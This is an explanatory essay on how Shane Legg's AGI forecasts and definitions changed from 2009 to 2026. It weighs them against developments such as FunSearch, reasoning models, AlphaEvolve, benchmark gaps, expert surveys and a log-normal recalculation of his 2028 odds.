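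Legg named multimodality as the next landmark. He expected people to look back on text-only chatbots as old-fashioned, because newer models would also understand speech, images and video. He thought large amounts of video would give them a more grounded understanding of the world. When Patel asked why Gato, DeepMind's earlier attempt at a single model for many kinds of data, had not had more influence, he said it was still early. The forecast soon came true. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, which it had trained on text, images, audio and video together, and in 2024 OpenAI released a model that could hold a spoken conversation. People may not remember multimodality as the main landmark, though, because the reasoning models that arrived in the same period probably changed more of what AI could do.

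He saw no "big walls" ahead, and thought a number of years of research would probably solve all of these problems.

### Where 2028 came from

Patel also quoted Legg's December 2011 forecast and asked how he could have been so accurate so early. Legg said he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He took from it that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both keep growing exponentially for decades. Together these trends would make algorithms that scale well increasingly valuable, so people would look for them. A better algorithm would then make additional data and chips worth more, which would attract further investment.

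Extending these trends, he expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would then start to happen. By 2023 he thought this first step had arrived, and he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected complaints in 2029 if AGI hadn't arrived, even though he had given it only even odds.

Language models had passed this threshold for text well before the interview. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 900 million words. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, on two trillion tokens, or very roughly 1.5 trillion words, which is over 1,500 lifetimes' worth. Vision involves far more data. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. At that rate, two eyes would send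 around four million gigabytes over 80 years of waking life, some 500 times the size of Llama 2's training text. Much of that stream is repetitive, so its raw size overstates the information it carries, but whether a model has trained on "more data than a human lifetime" clearly depends on which data one counts.

The forecast is about as old as Legg said, since he had held to 2025 for a decade before he refined it in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The reasoning he gave in 2023 is harder to find in his early statements. The 2009 post discusses Kurzweil only in connection with computing power. Legg had long doubted Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate was increasing, though he now saw some evidence for it. Neither the post nor the three assumptions of the Halloween scenario, as Wood summarised them, mention growth in data.

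Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg* is undated but comes from soon after the thesis. In it, Legg predicted an AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. He expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He thought recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time while keeping a memory of what came before, were "ripe for a revolution". Data doesn't come up in this interview either. The trend that SmartData Collective picked out from his Singularity Summit talk was again the growth of computing.

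This seems more likely to reflect a later change of emphasis than a gap in the record, because Legg's 2009 post was his attempt to lay out his reasons, and it discussed hardware and neuroscience at length. He may well have noticed Kurzweil's point about data in 2001, but by 2023 the success of models trained on most of the public internet had made it look far more important than it had in 2009. The brain's reward system, which had been half of his earlier case, was no longer part of his account.

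### Stepping beyond the training data

The claim about search was the boldest technical prediction in the interview, and evidence for it appeared within two months. In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind published FunSearch, which paired a language model with a program that scored its output. The model wrote short programs, the scorer ran them, and the best ones went back into the prompt as examples to improve on. After about a million attempts, it had found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496. Few of the attempts were any good, but the search picked those out and built on them, much as Legg had described.

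Reasoning models are a more difficult case. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In training it makes a group of attempts at the same question, and a program checks each final answer and awards a reward, r. Each attempt then receives a score

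A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer the success, the harder training pushes towards it.

DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of this kind of reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write longer chains of reasoning, recheck its steps and start again with a different approach. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's but abandoned it. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, and the team could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning well enough to guide the search.

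So this advance did not require explicit tree search, but it did involve search in a looser sense. Training samples many attempts and reinforces the ones that work, and the finished model generates ideas and discards bad ones within a single chain of text. Legg had spoken of searching "through spaces of possibilities", without saying that a separate program had to do it.

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model abilities it lacked before. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models and their base models many tries at each problem. The reasoning models solved more problems on a single try, but with enough tries the base models caught up and often solved more. This can happen because even a model that finds the right answer only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of finding it at least once in 256 tries. On this evidence, reinforcement learning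 mostly made right answers more frequent. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replied by training a model for much longer, and it then solved some problems that its base model failed however many tries it had.

The evidence is clearer where developers build an explicit search around a language model. In May 2025, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. In AlphaEvolve, language models edit whole programs, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further edits. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a comparable method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

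AlphaEvolve also beat a record in an old geometry problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions the best arrangement then known had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The new arrangement closely fits what Legg called a hidden gem, an object that nobody had found in a space too large to check by hand.

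Neither result was in any training data, because nobody had found it before. Both came from a system with a search built around its language models, so they support Legg's prediction but don't show whether long chains of reasoning would have been enough. If such chains also count as search, his prediction has held up well. If he meant something like AlphaGo's tree search, DeepSeek's experience suggests that he required more than was necessary. The looser reading is hard to disprove, though, because almost any sustained effort at a hard problem involves trying things and discarding them. A counterexample would be a model that wrote a new and important proof on its first attempt, with no scratch work.

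## The 2025 interview: minimal AGI by 2028

In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, released on 11 December 2025, the host, mathematician Hannah Fry, asked Legg whether current systems showed little sparks of AGI. He said they showed a lot more than sparks, but he didn't think AGI had arrived. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. He said it could take one year or five, and guessed about two. He expected "full AGI" three to six years after that, which would put it in the early 2030s.

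Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg chose this bar because a machine below it would fail at things we expect anyone to be able to do, while a much higher bar would exclude many people. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats that very few people manage, such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Developers could build a minimal AGI without knowing how to build a full one. Legg didn't expect minimal AGI to transform the world by itself, since a typical person can't do what Einstein or Mozart did.

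Legg thought other popular definitions missed the "general" in AGI. One proposed test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. He said a trading program might do that and nothing else, and that a lot of people would struggle to do it.

### The two-stage test

Legg gave more detail about the two-stage test he had outlined in 2023, which consists of a broad set of tasks with known human scores, followed by a search for failures. The first stage might contain thousands of tasks, and a system that fails any of them is not a minimal AGI. In the second, a team has a month or two, perhaps longer, to find a failure, and can look inside the system and try whatever they like. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

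The second stage makes the test harder to game, because a company that trains a model on the kinds of task in a known battery still can't prepare it for every task a hostile team might invent. But the two-month limit is a weakness, because one of the abilities Legg considers most important is learning a job over an extended period, and the team can't observe a year of learning in two months.

Legg had already helped to write a more detailed scheme in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI". The paper rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The paper places Legg's definition of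 AGI at the Competent level.

The match is loose because the paper sets a higher standard on specialised tasks than what people typically do. It compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it judges English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. If a fifth of adults can read music, the median music reader is better at it than about 90% of all adults.

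Legg's spoken rule is stricter about how many tasks an AGI must pass. Morris and colleagues expected the requirement to be a very high percentage of tasks but probably not 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too and are still generally intelligent. Legg allowed no failures. If skills were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would reach the median on all of ten tasks. Real skills tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but hardly anyone would reach the median on thousands of tasks. Minimal AGI would therefore be well beyond a typical person if it had to reach the median on every task, but much closer to one if it only had to match what nearly everyone can do. Legg didn't say exactly what level he would require, and a paper he co-wrote the following year, Genewein and colleagues, again requires median human performance on "most" tasks.

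### Continual learning and visual reasoning

Legg described current systems as uneven. He said they can work in about 150 languages and give details about the small New Zealand town where he grew up, but fail at things most people find easy. He named two main weaknesses.

One weakness was continual learning. Employers expect a new employee to pick up the job over time, and models were poor at this. The other was visual reasoning. A model could recognise a red car and a blue car in a picture but might not work out that the blue one was larger and only looked smaller because it was further away. Models also had trouble counting the lines that meet at one point of a network diagram, which a person does by looking at each line in turn.

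Fry asked whether larger models would fix this. Legg said the answer depended on the problem and was not just larger models or more data. For visual reasoning, he suggested collecting data that requires it, since models then learn to do it. Continual learning, he said, would need changes to the algorithms and architecture. New information might go into a retrieval system, which he compared to episodic memory, and other processes would train it into the underlying model over time.

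Suppose someone tells an AI bookkeeper that a certain supplier tends to bill twice. It can save this fact in its store and retrieve it when the supplier's next invoice arrives. The ability to spot invoices that look wrong is harder to write down, because it comes from hundreds of cases. The second step would help here, with developers training the model on the accumulated records, probably mixed with older material to preserve what it learned earlier.

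The design closely resembles the 1995 theory of the hippocampus and cortex, and it would give models the episodic memory that Legg had told Patel they lacked. By 2025, chatbots such as ChatGPT already had a simple version of the first step, saving notes about their users and retrieving them in later conversations, but turning such notes into lasting skills was harder.

Legg's 2023 comparison between language models and AIXI also left out this gap. AIXI never stops learning, whereas a language model's weights mostly stay fixed once training ends. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture and training method, not the finished model. Legg had considered search essential in 2023, but he did not mention a lack of it when he listed weaknesses for Fry, by which time reasoning models were in wide use.

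Other researchers had identified the same two gaps. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes a set of tests that gives equal weight to ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and the largest remaining problems appeared to be visual processing and continual learning. In the underlying paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), GPT-5 earned four of the ten points for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. Because the overall score is an average, a system could score 90% without being able to remember anything from the day before, and it would still fail Legg's test.

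The visual gap was still wide at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of visual problems that need little language or background knowledge, reported scores of 49.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 94.1% for adults. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures are a baseline for measuring progress and don't describe current systems.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published a report on the future of the field in 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared the report, alongside a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

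Legg hadn't claimed that scale alone would be enough, so he could have answered "unlikely" himself and kept his forecast. The panel identified some of the same problems he did, reporting that current systems can't learn continuously and lack the structured episodic memory that people have.

Most of the respondents probably did disagree with Legg about the remedy. Over 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, relying heavily on explicit symbols and rules. Legg's proposals to Fry involved data, memory and further training, with no symbolic component.

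The harder disagreement to measure is about time. Legg saw no fundamental blockers and expected researchers to close the gaps over a number of years. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough might expect the missing pieces in three years or in thirty, and the survey's question about scaling doesn't distinguish between the two. About two-thirds of the participants worked in academia, so the result also says little about opinion inside the companies that build the largest models. (Those companies have their own reasons for optimism.)

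### What 2028 has meant

When Fry brought up his forecast, Legg said people could see it on his blog from 2009. The blog did give 2028 then, but as the mean of his distribution. In 2011 that year was the median. In 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI. He repeated the 2025 forecast to the Financial Times in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview.

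Legg's 2025 definition of minimal AGI is essentially the definition of AGI he gave Patel in 2023. The word "minimal" only distinguishes it from full AGI, which is more demanding.

The comparison with 2009 is less certain. Legg was then forecasting roughly human-level AI, which most naturally means AI about as capable as a typical person. But he admitted to Fry that not defining AGI when he proposed the term was perhaps a mistake. If "human-level" in 2009 included the best human scientists, the forecast to compare it with is his current one for full AGI, and his date has slipped by several years.

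Legg's confidence has also changed, even though his estimate has stayed at 50%. The chance of an event happening by a deadline should normally fall as time passes without it, unless encouraging news arrives. The following calculation, which is not Legg's, uses his 2009 figures to estimate the size of that fall.

In 2011 Legg described his unchanged forecast as a log-normal distribution, so the calculation uses that shape. Counting from the start of 2010, his mode of 2025 is 15 years away and his mean of 2028 is 18 years away. For a log-normal with parameters μ and σ,

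mode = e^(μ − σ²) and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 18/15 = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is then 15 · e^(σ²), or 16.9 years, which falls at about the start of 2027. The curve puts 89% of its probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036. Legg had given that range 90%, so the fit seems reasonable.

On this curve, AGI had a 28% chance of arriving by late October 2023 and a 63% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Since AGI had not arrived by the time of the Patel interview, the 35-point difference has to be divided by the remaining 72 points, which gives a 49% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Legg's 50% in 2023 was therefore almost exactly what his old forecast implied. If AGI has still not arrived, the same method gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 28% in mid-September 2026.

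| Curve and deadline | October 2023 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 mode and mean, by the end of 2028 | 49% | 34% | 28% |
| 2009 mode and mean, by the start of 2028 | 40% | 24% | 16% |
| 2011 Q&A answers, by the end of 2028 | 29% | 19% | 15% |

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If "by 2028" means before the year begins, they fall by around ten points. They fall further with a log-normal curve fitted to Legg's 2011 Q&A answers, which gave late arrival a much higher probability. But under every version, the chance at the end of 2025 is well below 50%.

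Repeating 50% in 2025 was therefore more optimistic than the old curve. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the calculation accounts only for the absence of AGI, and Legg had also watched two years of rapid progress. He may equally have kept the number because it was round and, by then, famous. Some of the difference would also be explained if minimal AGI is easier than what he had in mind in 2009.

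### Is it already here?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", though Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived and cited Astra's abilities.

Legg disagreed, telling the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI. He said Astra did impressive things but in his view didn't meet OpenAI's own definition, which concerns most economically valuable cognitive work. He also said that capabilities must not get ahead of safety measures, and thought a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models was worth considering.

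His argument about OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether Astra passes his own test. Morris and colleagues matched OpenAI's threshold to Exceptional AGI, two levels above where they placed Legg's, so a system could miss OpenAI's threshold and still meet his. Under his own rules, Astra would fail if there were an ordinary cognitive task it couldn't do, but the remarks reported by 凤凰网科技 don't include one.

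Even within Google DeepMind, "AGI" refers to different levels of capability. Legg now co-leads the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched that September to study what AGI would mean for society. The company defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is closer to what Legg calls full AGI. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system that knows only pre-Einstein physics could discover relativity. If passing it is part of what he means by AGI, he expects something like full AGI several years before Legg does.

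A stricter definition of AGI can go with a much later date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of experts and experienced forecasters. The survey defined AGI as outperforming top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050. The participants may also have been more cautious than Legg, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

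### Exceptional feats before ordinary competence

Legg's two dates suggest that AI will reach typical human abilities first and exceptional ones some years later. In mathematics, exceptional abilities have come first. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AI systems had helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject. Two months earlier, Legg still thought it was too soon to declare even minimal AGI.

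This is consistent with what he told Fry. He said that models would reach professional level "and beyond", perhaps in coding and mathematics, while researchers were still working on the ordinary failures. Full AGI also requires the whole range of human cognition, not just one subject. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the machine behind the proofs does not yet decide for itself which theory to look for.

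Still, they make his gap of three to six years harder to justify. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Nobody has an equally quick way to check whether an assistant has learned a job properly over six months. If systems gain abilities in order of how easily developers can test them, some ordinary skills may be among the last, and the first system to pass Legg's minimal test could already have many of the exceptional abilities he reserved for full AGI. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". The wait for full AGI could then be shorter than Legg said, unless new physical theories turn out to be as hard to check as long-term office work.
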